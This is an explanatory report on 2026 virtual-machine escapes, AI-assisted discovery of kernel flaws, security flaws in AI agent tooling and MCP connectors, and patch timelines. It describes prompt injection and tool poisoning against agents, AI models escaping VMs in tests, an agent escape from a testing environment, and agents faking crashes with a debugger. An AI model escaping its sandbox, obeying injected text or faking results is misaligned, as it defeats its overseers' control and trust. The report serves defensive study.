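The fix drops packets whose checksum instructions point into the header. Some distributions took weeks to deliver it. Gerke reports that the developer responsible, Michael Tsirkin, called the fix an additional safeguard and said a fuller check of incoming instructions would follow. Yibelo thinks other network code may contain the same mistake.

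### How much of PwnEscape was AI's work

Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days with an experimental system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine. The model cost them less than $700. Clubic reports that the researchers chose the direction of the search, tested hypotheses and confirmed the results. CNews' *Где остановится атака*, a Russian article on virtualisation security, reports that they started by asking how far an untrusted guest could influence the host's kernel without attacking KVM at all. This ruled out the obvious places to look and led them to the network code. The question resembles the hint that led Theori's tool to Copy Fail.

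The $700, like the $50 for the OpenBSD flaw, covers only the search that succeeded. Others in Vercel's contest presumably spent money and found nothing. Even so, finding one escape from a production-grade design no longer requires a large budget.

Adel Ka, who works on security at Perplexity AI, claims to have found the flaw again in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty. Cybernews reports that Ka's AI assistant needed a one-word hint, "VirtIO". Yibelo replied that rediscovery became much easier once people discussed the flaw on public mailing lists. If Ka's account is right, an announcement with almost no technical content was enough to guide a search, which would weaken the secrecy assumption.

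### Old memory code and nested virtualisation

Several other KVM escapes came from memory management, and three of them arise under nested virtualisation. Nested virtualisation involves three address tables, but the processor can apply only two, so KVM must merge two of them in software. It does this with shadow paging, an older method that ordinary virtual machines no longer need on modern processors.

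Januscape is a use-after-free error in that code. Hyunwoo Kim, who also found Dirty Frag, showed that a guest could use it to corrupt the host kernel's tables. Root.cz's *Januscape* dates the faulty code to August 2010 and the fix to June 2026. The flaw affects both Intel and AMD processors, but an attacker needs root in the guest and a host that permits nested virtualisation. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026), Kim considers public clouds that offer nested virtualisation to untrusted customers especially exposed. Google paid a $250,000 reward for the vulnerability, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

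According to The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape*, Kim found Zapscape in the same part of KVM. The exploit also needs nested virtualisation. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape* says that the public demonstration created a file owned by root on the host, so it did more than crash the machine. Kim's third escape, ITScape, exploited a flaw in the code that imitates an interrupt controller, the component that tells a processor when a device needs attention. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) calls it the first publicly documented escape from KVM on Arm processors.

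In November, Oren Yomtov of Terra Security disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-99312, which affects nested virtualisation on AMD processors. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers read about 127 GB of memory on a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean and made one controlled write. The flaw came from an incomplete fix in 2022. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* adds that an attacker could read and change the memory of other virtual machines on the host.

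| Escape | Where the flaw was | Age | Main condition | AI's part in finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | KVM's interrupt code for Arm | Not reported | A KVM host with an Arm processor | None reported |
| Januscape | KVM's shadow paging | 16 years | Nested virtualisation | None reported |
| Zapscape | KVM's shadow paging | Not reported | Nested virtualisation | None reported |
| PwnEscape | The host's network code | 18 years | A virtio network card | Main reasoning engine, under human direction |
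| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM's nested paging for AMD | 4 years | Nested virtualisation | None reported |

Kim and Yomtov may have used AI without saying so, but nothing published about these four flaws justifies crediting it. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who contrasts the bounty that motivated one researcher with AI tools that could search every neglected part of the kernel at once. Krell was making a prediction about later discoveries, which PwnEscape fits fairly well.

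Switching off nested virtualisation blocks three of the five with little effect on most customers, but some services need it. After the series of KVM flaws, iximiuz Labs turned it off and had to suspend its course on running Firecracker securely.

### The flaw in a memory-safe monitor

Most of these errors would have been harder to make in a memory-safe language, and some newer monitors, including Firecracker, are written in Rust. The flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported in April was in a monitor of this kind. Mythos Preview found that a guest could write outside the intended area of the monitor's memory on the host.

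Rust's compiler can verify ordinary code, but a monitor has to read and write the guest's memory and communicate with hardware through raw addresses. The compiler can't check whether these addresses are valid. Rust allows such operations only in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for the checks. The mistake was in one of these operations. Reviewers, human or AI, can use the marking to find the small part of the program that needs the most careful reading.

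The researchers expected that the flaw could easily be used to cause a crash, but Mythos Preview couldn't produce a working exploit. The flaw is therefore much weaker evidence against virtual machine isolation than PwnEscape. The researchers withheld the monitor's name because its developers hadn't yet fixed the flaw, and the name still doesn't appear to be public.

NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that Amazon disclosed on 7 April. A guest with root access could crash the monitor and, under additional conditions, perhaps run code on the host. This could be the flaw that Mythos Preview found, but it may well be a different one, because the record doesn't mention Mythos Preview and Amazon already had corrected versions available.

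### How much privileged code each design exposes

Hypervisor designs differ in how much code a guest's requests reach and in what an attacker gains by compromising that code. CNews argues that these differences are a better basis for comparing designs than the number of CVEs.

| Design | What controls guest memory | What handles devices and network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| KVM with QEMU | The host's Linux kernel | QEMU, with its many devices, and the same kernel |
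| KVM with Firecracker | The host's Linux kernel | A small monitor with few devices, and the same kernel |
| Xen | A small separate hypervisor | Usually a privileged virtual machine running Linux |
| Microsoft's Hyper-V | A small separate hypervisor | A privileged virtual machine running Windows |
| VMware ESXi | VMware's own kernel | VMware's own kernel and a process for each guest |

The best direct comparison of the first two designs comes from Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). A researcher at the security company asked an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on his Debian computer. He counts three escapes, but in the first the model only crashed the host while trying to exploit Januscape. In the second, it combined two flaws in an outdated networking library, whose developers had already fixed both. He then rebuilt QEMU and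 the library from the latest source. After about 12 hours, the model escaped again by chaining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

Against Firecracker, the model again crashed the host through flaws in the Linux kernel, but it didn't escape. This was a small test on one developer's computer, which was unusually vulnerable because its owner had turned off the protections against processor flaws. The difference from QEMU still makes sense, because the final exploit chain passed through QEMU's devices, KVM and the networking library. Firecracker leaves out many of QEMU's devices and doesn't need that library.

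Firecracker can't remove the host's kernel. PwnEscape went through that kernel, so a microVM's short list of devices offered no protection against it. MicroVMs still compare favourably with containers, since a container can usually make hundreds of different system calls directly to the host's kernel.

CNews prefers Xen, which starts before any operating system and keeps only the essential functions in its most privileged layer. The article describes this design accurately, but Xen's advantage over KVM depends on how an operator configures it. In an ordinary Xen installation, guests' packets pass through the Linux kernel of the privileged virtual machine, known as dom0. An attacker who takes over dom0 doesn't control the hypervisor itself, but the practical difference may be small because dom0 manages the other guests. Operators can also choose to set up a separate virtual machine for the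 network driver, with no control over the others, which would contain a flaw like PwnEscape much better.

Hyper-V divides the work in a similar way. None of the 2026 escapes above involved Hyper-V, but that is weak evidence of its strength, because KVM's source code is public and companies offer large prizes for breaking KVM. VMware's design avoids Linux but still has the underlying problem. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in VMware's virtual network adapter that let an administrator inside a guest run code on the host. A STAR Labs researcher reported it through the Pwn2Own contest, and Broadcom, which owns VMware, rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

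### More escapes, or more attention

Five KVM escapes were publicly documented in about six months, but without a reliable yearly count for comparison, it is unclear whether this is the sharp rise it appears to be. Pwn2Own contestants were already winning prizes for escapes before this series began.

The flaws whose age is known had been in the code for between 4 and 18 years, so the increase comes from more discovery, not from KVM suddenly getting worse. One person found three of the five. One reason for the increase is that Google, Vercel and DigitalOcean all ran programmes that paid for such reports. Names like Januscape and Zapscape also attract more attention than a CVE number alone would.

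Publicity can't fully explain the rise, because a flaw with a working demonstration is real whatever its name. AI is known to have contributed only in the cases of PwnEscape and the Trail of Bits chain, which isn't among the five. Those are also the cases in which the search took days or hours of work. If AI tools were responsible for most of the increase, many people would probably be reporting escapes at about the same time, as happened with ordinary kernel bugs, but so far only a few have.

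The opening claim of Cybernews's article on PwnEscape, that KVM machines "were never truly isolated", goes too far. Almost none of the hundreds of publicly known Linux root exploits works from a guest against its host, and press reports mention no malicious use of PwnEscape or the November flaw. The isolation assumption remains reasonable against an intruder with a ready-made kernel exploit, but it is much less safe against a customer who can rent a machine, copy the provider's published design in a laboratory and let a model search it for days. Moving untrusted code from containers into microVMs is still good advice.

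## Software that runs and confines AI agents

Much of the untrusted code that now runs in containers and microVMs comes from AI agents. Another set of programs, many written since late 2024, runs between the model and the sandbox, and these programs have their own flaws.

### The parts of an agent

The program that carries out a model's commands works in a loop, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe as observing, reasoning and acting. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test:

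1. The assistant's main program sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running shell commands.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a file name.
3. The program decides whether to allow this, sometimes by asking the developer, and then does it.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next action or gives a final answer.

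Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Aider and Cline come with file and shell tools. To reach a company's database or a calendar, most agents use connectors, usually built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that the agent's program contains a client, which talks to an MCP server, and the server carries out the agent's requests. Some servers are websites, while others run on the user's machine, under the user's account and with access to the user's files.

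The last part is an optional container or virtual machine around the agent. Without one, the agent can do whatever its user can.

### Why this code matters as much as system software

A kernel decides which requests from untrusted programs to carry out. An agent's program and its connectors do a similar job, because the model's requests may depend on text that a stranger wrote in a code repository, a web page or a server's reply. A request that a connector handles carelessly may reach the shell without any other check. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol fixes the format of requests but doesn't enforce privilege limits or check that a tool's behavior matches its description.

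The processor helps a kernel enforce its decisions, but it doesn't do the same for the program that runs an agent, because the operating system treats that program as an ordinary application with all of its user's rights. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the program usually gains the user's rights, not root. On a developer's laptop the difference may be small, because the developer's own account can already read the source code and the passwords for the company's servers.

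### Four kinds of ordinary flaw

**Command injection.** mcp-remote connects agents to MCP servers on other machines. A server could supply a login URL whose contents affected a command that mcp-remote gave to the operating system, so a hostile server could run commands on the user's machine. GCVE (2025) lists this as CVE-2025-6514, and Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package* (2025) gives 0.1.16 as the fixed version.

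**Project files that run code.** A text editor can usually open a stranger's project without running its code, but a coding assistant may start programs specified in the project's files. Claude Code therefore first asks whether the user trusts the folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug that let a project's code run before the user answered. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) rates the bug 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. MITRE's *CVE 2025 65099* (2025) records a similar flaw involving plugins for the package manager Yarn, fixed in 1.0.39. An attacker needed the user to start Claude Code in a hostile folder, which can happen whenever a developer looks at someone else's code.

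**Path checks.** Assistants are often supposed to change files only inside the project's folder, called the workspace. This is easy to get wrong because several paths can lead to the same file. A path can start in the workspace and then lead out of it, by going up a level or through a link. A check that looks only at the beginning of the path would approve it. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports CVE-2026-81837, a vulnerability that let the assistant Roo-Code apply changes to files outside its workspace.

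**Missing logins.** A connector meant for one person can be set to accept connections only from that person's machine, but some developers let it listen on every network the machine is connected to and leave out the login. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports such settings in 9.6% of servers in a scan of the official MCP registry, or about 6.8% after allowing for false positives. When Padilla tested servers already on the Internet, 106 of 464 in one July run let anyone use their tools without credentials.

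Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers he audited lacked OAuth, which is one way of logging in. Some of those servers used fixed tokens or API keys instead, and a server that offers only public data may not need a login at all. But Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls, and that is hard to justify.

### Prompt injection is a different problem

In prompt injection, a model follows hostile instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. A web page might contain an instruction to send the user's files to some address. The model then sends them using a tool it has permission to use, and the tool works correctly, so developers have no defective code to patch. They can instead train the model to resist such instructions, ask the user to approve more actions, or give the agent fewer permissions.

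Vulnerability records blur this distinction. Lv and colleagues list 12 CVEs from their work, and about half describe hostile text in a README file, a code comment, a coding guideline or a tool's reply. Most of these are labelled "code injection", but so is an ordinary software flaw in the agent MetaGPT, which would import and run Python files that an attacker had planted in its workspace. Labels also differ between two nearly identical cases in which a hostile coding guideline led an agent to write unsafe database queries, with the Aider case recorded as SQL injection and the MetaGPT case as code injection.

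Counts of agent CVEs are hard to interpret. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites more than 30 from a single research project, IDEsaster, but such a total can mix defects that a patch removes with behaviour that developers can only make less likely.

The two problems can also combine. In the attacks that Sun and colleagues consider, hostile text causes the model to pass a dangerous value to a faulty connector. Fixing the connector stops such an attack even if the model still follows the hostile text. The models sometimes stopped the attack by accident when they cleaned up a strange-looking value before passing it on, but the researchers' system could get around this by rewording the request.

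A control can limit an attack that it doesn't detect. For example, a sandbox can keep an agent away from files it doesn't need, even though it can't recognise a hostile sentence. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack at another, which seems too pessimistic as a guide to protection.

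### What the surveys found

Researchers have scanned large numbers of connectors, with very different results. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning, meaning hostile instructions hidden in a tool's description, in 5.5%. Kraishan looked for tool poisoning in 14,353 servers and found none. Padilla reports it in 47 of 414, but he also counted tools whose definitions changed during a session. Kraishan's search patterns would miss disguised instructions, so zero is too low, but crude poisoning must be rare in the official registry.

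The easiest method is to search the code for suspicious patterns. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted about 1,410 servers that refer to operating-system commands. Being able to run commands doesn't necessarily mean a server has a problem, since a connector for running tests has to run them.

Kraishan's scanner flagged command injection in 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of the 42 findings he checked by hand were real. Correcting for false positives lowers the share to 0.18%, and the share for all high-severity problems together from 11.1% to about 7.6%. He did all the labelling himself, so another reviewer might have classified some findings differently.

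*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Xiaofan Li and Xing Gao, 2025) reports far fewer false positives. Li and Gao's scanner flagged 377 servers in one registry, and 37 of the 41 they checked (90%) were vulnerable. They accepted a finding if a tool's input reached a dangerous function without any check, while Kraishan counted every doubtful case as false. These different standards probably explain part of the gap between their 90% and Kraishan's 17%.

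Running the connector settles more of these doubts. Sun and colleagues collected 39,884 repositories and did the following:

1. A conventional analyser, CodeQL, traced whether a tool's input could reach a function that runs commands, fetches web addresses or opens files.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote ordinary-looking requests meant to make an agent use that tool.
3. An agent carried out each request on a test copy of the server, with extra code that recorded whether the input reached the dangerous function.
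4. The model revised the failed requests and tried again.

This confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by publication. On 130 servers that two experts had judged safe, the system raised no false alarms. Two existing scanners, also using GPT-5.4 in this comparison, wrongly flagged 24.6% and 43.1% of these servers, often because a harmless tool had a powerful-sounding purpose. At the lower rate, a scan of all 39,884 repositories would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms.

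The system also missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws (7.7%), but it had discovered 67 of those 130 itself. The researchers say the misses involved kinds of flaw it doesn't look for, so all 10 were presumably among the other 63. A fairer miss rate is therefore about 16%.

Lv and colleagues applied a similar idea to five popular coding agents, using Claude Opus 4.6. Their system maps how an agent's components connect and marks weak points and existing protections. It then uses a conversation of up to five turns to test each route from outside text to a dangerous action. It tested 70 routes and confirmed 44 flaws, with at least six in each agent. The process took about 40 minutes per agent.

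| Study | Sample | Method | Result | False positives | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Servers in one registry | Code rules | 377 servers flagged | 4 of 41 checked | None reported |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Data-flow analysis and test runs | 106 flaws, in at most 0.3% of repositories | 0 of 130 safe servers | Wrote and revised the tests |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Automated probing | 68 reportable flaws, in at most 16% of servers | Not reported | None reported |
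| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers | 31 text patterns | About 7.6% with a high-severity problem | 44% of findings checked | None reported |
| Lv and colleagues | 5 coding agents | Mapping and test conversations | 44 flaws, in all 5 agents | None on a set of 20 known flaws | Searched the code and wrote the tests |

The shares aren't comparable because Sun and colleagues looked for three kinds of flaw and required a working exploit, while most of Kraishan's 7.6% consists of missing logins. Five coding agents also can't represent all coding agents, though each of the five had more than 24,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

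AI tools clearly made the discoveries in two of these studies, but the structure around the model mattered a lot. Lv and colleagues tested their system on 20 known flaws in the agent OpenClaw, and it found 15. In three attempts on its own, Opus 4.6 found none, two and two. Inside the system, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 found seven flaws in Aider, one fewer than Opus. The public records for the mcp-remote and Claude Code flaws contain no mention of AI, and GitLab credits a person who reported one of them through a bug bounty site.

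### What the sandbox rests on

A sandbox can limit the damage from an ordinary flaw or from prompt injection. One flaw that Sun and colleagues found gave an attacker root access, but only inside the container where the agent ran.

Agent developers rarely write their own kernels or hypervisors, so an agent's sandbox has the same weaknesses as other containers and microVMs, such as PwnEscape. Agents are also riskier to confine than most programs, because a coding agent starts with a shell, a compiler and a model that may be able to write an exploit. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' July escape through a public Linux kernel flaw happened in a testing environment (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

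Even a perfect sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. If an agent's shell runs in a microVM but one of its connectors runs on the user's laptop, a command-injection flaw in the connector lets an attacker access the laptop without attacking the hypervisor.

### Which assumptions agent tooling ever met

The search assumption is about well-tested code, and most connectors have never been well tested. The official registry's oldest entry dates from September 2025. Half of the servers Kraishan scanned had no more than one star on GitHub, so probably no one except their developers had read them. He found real problems by searching for 31 text patterns, without using AI. The popular coding agents have many more users, but 40 minutes of automated work per agent was enough to find several flaws in each.

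Exploitation did not take rare skill either. Address randomisation and stack canaries protect against memory errors, but they do not help when a program passes untrusted text to the shell. Sun and colleagues' main difficulty was getting the agent to pass the text along unchanged, which GPT-5.4 managed by trial and error.

It is harder to judge how well keeping reports private protects users, because nobody has measured how often different people find the same flaw in a connector. Padilla follows the usual practice of giving developers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and 49 of his 68 reports were still private when he published his findings. But the code is often public and the flaws are simple, so anyone else with a scanner could find them. Obscure connectors were probably protected mainly because no attacker had bothered to look at them, and that protection weakens when one scan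 can cover 39,884 repositories.

Agent tooling relies on the underlying kernel or hypervisor for any isolation. A connector that runs under the user's own account has no further boundary between it and the user's files, so the assumption that it is isolated was never true.

The patching assumption comes closest to being true, at least for the large products. Claude Code normally updates itself, and the operator of a remote connector can fix it for every user at once. Small projects also change quickly. Half of the repositories in Kraishan's census had received new code within 16 days of his snapshot. But 193 of the 464 live servers in one of Padilla's runs had disappeared three days later, and a developer who has abandoned a project may never release a fix for the copies other people installed.

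Fast updates also require users to trust whoever controls the next version. Kraishan found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one version, had moved to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. He thinks most of these moves were routine. But the registry doesn't record changes to what a server's tools do, and the protocol doesn't notify users when the host changes, so users can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

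## Whether patches arrive before exploits

A coding assistant can update itself overnight. A fix for the Linux kernel has to pass through several groups of people before it protects anyone:

1. Someone reports the flaw, either privately or on a public mailing list.
2. The maintainers of that part of the kernel write or review a patch and add it to their public source code. Torvalds later merges it into the main kernel.
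3. Other developers copy the patch into the stable kernels, which are older versions that receive only fixes.
4. Each distribution adapts the patch to its own kernels, tests them and releases a package.
5. Administrators install the package and restart the machine, which runs the old kernel until then.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) states that the third and fourth steps often take dozens of days, and occasionally more than half a year when someone overlooks a patch.

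A machine's exposure window starts when the first usable exploit appears and ends when the machine is running a fixed kernel. If the machine is patched before an exploit appears, it has no exposure window. The patching assumption is that most machines have a short window or none.

### The window for PwnEscape

Yibelo's team presumably had a working leak of host memory by 1 September, when Vercel's contest closed. Counting from that day gives this timeline for the virtual machine escape:

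| Event | Date | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel developers accept the fix | 8 October | 37 |
| The fix enters the main kernel | 14 October | 43 |
| Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox have fixed packages, and Red Hat has them for some products | By the end of October | At most 60 |
| SUSE and Ubuntu release theirs | After October | More than 60 |

The first two dates come from Cybernews and the distributions' progress from iTnews. A company running its own hosts on Ubuntu was therefore exposed for over two months, plus the time it took to restart them. Restarting a host interrupts every virtual machine on it unless the operator moves them off first, and customers can't fix the problem from inside their virtual machines.

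For most of September, though, the only people known to have the exploit were its finders, who had no plans to attack anyone. An attacker who first learned of the flaw from the accepted patch had at least 23 days before Ubuntu's fix, minus the time needed to write an exploit. The 23-day figure matters unless someone else had found the flaw independently, in which case the 60-day figure does.

### Other Linux flaws of 2026

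PwnEscape wasn't unusually slow. For several other flaws, distributors were still working when the details came out.

| Flaw | First public fix | Details or exploit public | State of the fix at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 1 April | 29 April | Some distributions hadn't released it |
| GhostLock | 21 April | July | Debian had released it, but Amazon Linux hadn't |
| Dirty Frag | 5 May, for one of its two flaws | 7 May | No complete fix |
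| DirtyClone | By 2 June | 25 June | Ubuntu had released it for most supported versions |
| OVSwrap | By 24 July | 28 July | In the stable kernels for four days |

Theori gave kernel developers five weeks' notice of Copy Fail, according to FOSS Force's *Is It Panic Time?* (2026). That was long enough to fix the kernel but not every distribution, and when the exploit appeared, so many people were looking for updates that some Linux Mint download servers timed out. OpenNET's *GhostLock, BadEpoll и Januscape* dates the acceptance of GhostLock's fix to 21 April, more than ten weeks before the exploit came out, yet Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* lists several distributions that were still preparing updates in July. OVSwrap, another flaw that let ordinary users become root, had the shortest time between a finished fix and an exploit, by SecPod's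 dates.

DirtyClone went much better, with Ubuntu releasing its first fixes 23 days before the software company JFrog publicly disclosed the flaw, according to Linuxiac's *Canonical Confirms Ubuntu Fixes for DirtyClone Linux Kernel Flaw*. The CVE record had been public since 23 May, so anyone watching for new records could have known about the flaw ten days before those fixes. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically by default, often within a day, so many machines could have had the new kernel on disk well before JFrog's disclosure, but any that had not been restarted were still vulnerable.

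### Why a finished fix waits

In a patch dated 5 October, Linux kernel developers fixed a use-after-free error in the code that sets up TCP connections. The error might let anyone who can reach an open TCP port on a server crash the machine without logging in. Anthropic's researchers had reported the flaw, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*.

On 27 October, Anthropic announced that it had used an unreleased model to build an exploit that gave remote attackers root access to Linux servers. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026) reports that the exploit worked in a research environment, on servers that accept Multipath TCP, which can spread one connection over several network routes. In April, Mythos Preview had failed to take over a Linux machine remotely through any kernel flaw, so the kernel's defences against remote attackers had held for about six months. The Multipath TCP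 requirement excludes fewer servers than it seems to, because network services written in the Go programming language have accepted the protocol by default since Go 1.24, where the kernel supports it. An administrator may therefore have enabled it without knowing.

Two days after the announcement, and 24 days after the fix, Ubuntu's standard kernels were still vulnerable. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, was testing the patched kernels on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices, according to Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432*. The delay is hard to call negligent, because a kernel update that stops thousands of servers from starting would do more immediate damage than a flaw whose only known exploit was in Anthropic's hands.

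Canonical normally releases kernel updates in four-week cycles, with overlapping two-week cycles for serious security fixes. For Copy Fail, it brought the next security cycle forward to 3 May, still four days after the exploit came out, according to Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). In *Ubuntu 26.04 Kernel Security Updates Delay*, a paying customer complained about the wait for the Dirty Frag and Fragnesia fixes. Canonical now offers unfinished kernels to customers who want to test them themselves. This helps companies with a test laboratory, but smaller ones must still run either an untested kernel or a vulnerable one.

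### What a patch gives away

A patch shows which lines the developers thought were wrong. If it adds a check that a number is below 64, the old code probably misbehaved when the number was 64 or more, so an attacker knows to try those values. Since Linux developers work in public, anyone can read the patch weeks before a distribution delivers it.

Kim privately reported Dirty Frag on 30 April, according to The Record. A week later it was no longer secret, because a researcher had built an exploit from the public patch. The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026) quotes him calling this "standard practice", and he was right that people did it long before AI.

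Closed-source companies publish only the corrected binary, but researchers can compare it with the old one. In *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft*, Maine and Dang (2026) describe using Claude to analyse and reproduce a memory error that Apple had fixed in the macOS kernel's code for Windows file sharing.

Pu and colleagues measured how well AI agents can use a Linux kernel patch to write a program that crashes the unpatched kernel. They took 100 previously exploited flaws from Google's kernelCTF programme. For each flaw, their system, K-Repro, received only the patch. It built the kernel as it stood just before the fix and gave an agent tools to read the code, run programs in a virtual machine and inspect the kernel with a debugger. The agent had up to ten hours and no Internet access.

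| | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reproduced in one run | 56 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Average time per flaw | 19 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Average cost per flaw | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Reproduced without the patch's description | 39 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

The better model cost about $7 for each flaw it reproduced, counting failed attempts. All of its successes in the first run came within 34 minutes. Running it again on the flaws it had missed raised the total to 64, and further attempts reproduced no more.

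Memorised exploits don't explain much of this. The model reproduced 59% of flaws that developers had patched before its training data ended and 52% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It had more trouble with race conditions, where two operations have to overlap at the right moment, reproducing 29% of them compared with 64% of other flaws.

Pu and colleagues also looked at 13 flaws that had public write-ups but that no version of the system reproduced. In eight cases, the agent had misunderstood the flaw. One patch mentioned a type of object called a set, so the agents kept trying to corrupt sets, but the flaw corrupted the memory of a different object that the patch never mentioned. Two other failures came from very short race windows, and three from the test environment, such as a kernel built with the wrong options. In four runs, agents used the debugger to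 fake a crash, and the researchers counted those runs as failures.

The agents in these tests only had to cause a crash, which is far short of gaining root access. The models are also old, so the results may understate what newer ones can do. By April, Mythos Preview had written a complete root exploit from two patched flaws, and OpenAI's October pipeline turned most of the bugs it reproduced into root exploits.

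Developers have long described some security fixes in bland terms so that attackers won't notice them. In the study, the better model still succeeded in 6 of the 13 cases where the description didn't mention a bug that could be triggered. But the researchers had told it that the patch fixed a vulnerability. A real attacker has to find the right patch among thousands of changes, which the study didn't test. Running K-Repro on all 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 would cost about $112,000, at $5.96 for the average failed attempt. A quick first pass to discard the obviously harmless changes would make it much cheaper. Bland descriptions probably do little to delay an attacker who can spend that much.

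### What "minus seven days" means

Kroah-Hartman puts the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The figures come with no source and no definition of the date from which the time is counted, so they are less reliable than their popularity in talks suggests.

An average can be negative only if some attacks happen before day zero, which is usually the day of the patch or the disclosure. It doesn't mean that most do. Suppose attackers exploited four flaws 30 days before the patch and six flaws 8 days after it. The average is:

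(4 × −30 + 6 × 8) / 10 = −7.2 days

In this example, an administrator who installed every patch within a week would have avoided six out of ten attacks. A few zero-days that went unnoticed for a long time can pull the average below zero even when patching quickly works in most cases. The average also excludes flaws that were never exploited, which are the majority.

Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026 (Business Standard, 2026). That puts the 2026 average a day after the starting point, while the other series puts it a week before. Both could be correct if Recorded Future excludes attacks that precede disclosure, measures from a different event, or tracks different products. Without the definitions, nobody can combine the two series, and a fall "from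 63 days to 24 hours" would be meaningless.

Both series fall, which fits the evidence from Dirty Frag and Patch-to-PoC, but neither can show how much of the fall is due to AI. In Kroah-Hartman's figures, most of the fall had happened by 2024, when language models were of little use for writing kernel exploits.

### The load on maintainers

A patch can't start making its way to users until a maintainer has dealt with the bug report. In May, Slashdot quoted Torvalds as calling the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because so many people were reporting the same bugs. In the summary of his July talk, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the networking developers were the most affected, and he put "security" in quotation marks when he described the reports.

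Kicinski, who merges the patches, estimated that a third to a half of 648 networking patches were low-priority work driven by AI. Most of these presumably fixed real mistakes, and nobody can tell in advance which of them an attacker could use. But each one takes up a reviewer's time and delays more important patches.

Fixes have lagged far behind discoveries elsewhere too. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Five months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed. Even if all 202 were among the 1,587 serious flaws that reviewers had confirmed by May, only 13% of those flaws would have been fixed.

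Administrators also have more to install. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 security fixes, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025, according to Business Standard. A company that used to read each entry to decide which were urgent can hardly do that with several hundred at once. It can install everything immediately and risk breaking its systems, or test everything first and leave the flaws unpatched for longer.

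### How the process has changed

The kernel developers' main response has been to stop treating most AI-found bugs as secrets. This spares the security team a lot of forwarding, but distributions no longer get a head start. That head start probably helped little with flaws that several people found on the same day, but it may help a great deal with flaws that only the strongest model can find. A rule based on whether AI was involved therefore seems too crude, because the difficulty of finding the flaw matters more.

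Some flaws are still handled privately before disclosure. Openwall, which hosts the distributors' private mailing list, limits embargoes to 14 days. According to its records, a flaw in an OpenSSH patch stayed private for about a week in March 2026, and a group of flaws in the AppArmor security module ran slightly past the limit. The formal limit hasn't come down, but embargoes are getting shorter in practice because leaks end some of them early and developers never start others.

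The security team now asks people who report a flaw to copy in the maintainers of the affected code and include an initial patch. It has started to document its threat model so that fewer people report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, and there is now funding for a full-time developer to help. Other changes give users more time. OpenNET reports that Kim published a version of Januscape that only crashes the host and held back the one that takes it over. Kernel developers have discussed a "killswitch" that would let administrators turn off a vulnerable function until a patch arrives. It would have helped against Copy Fail but not against GhostLock.

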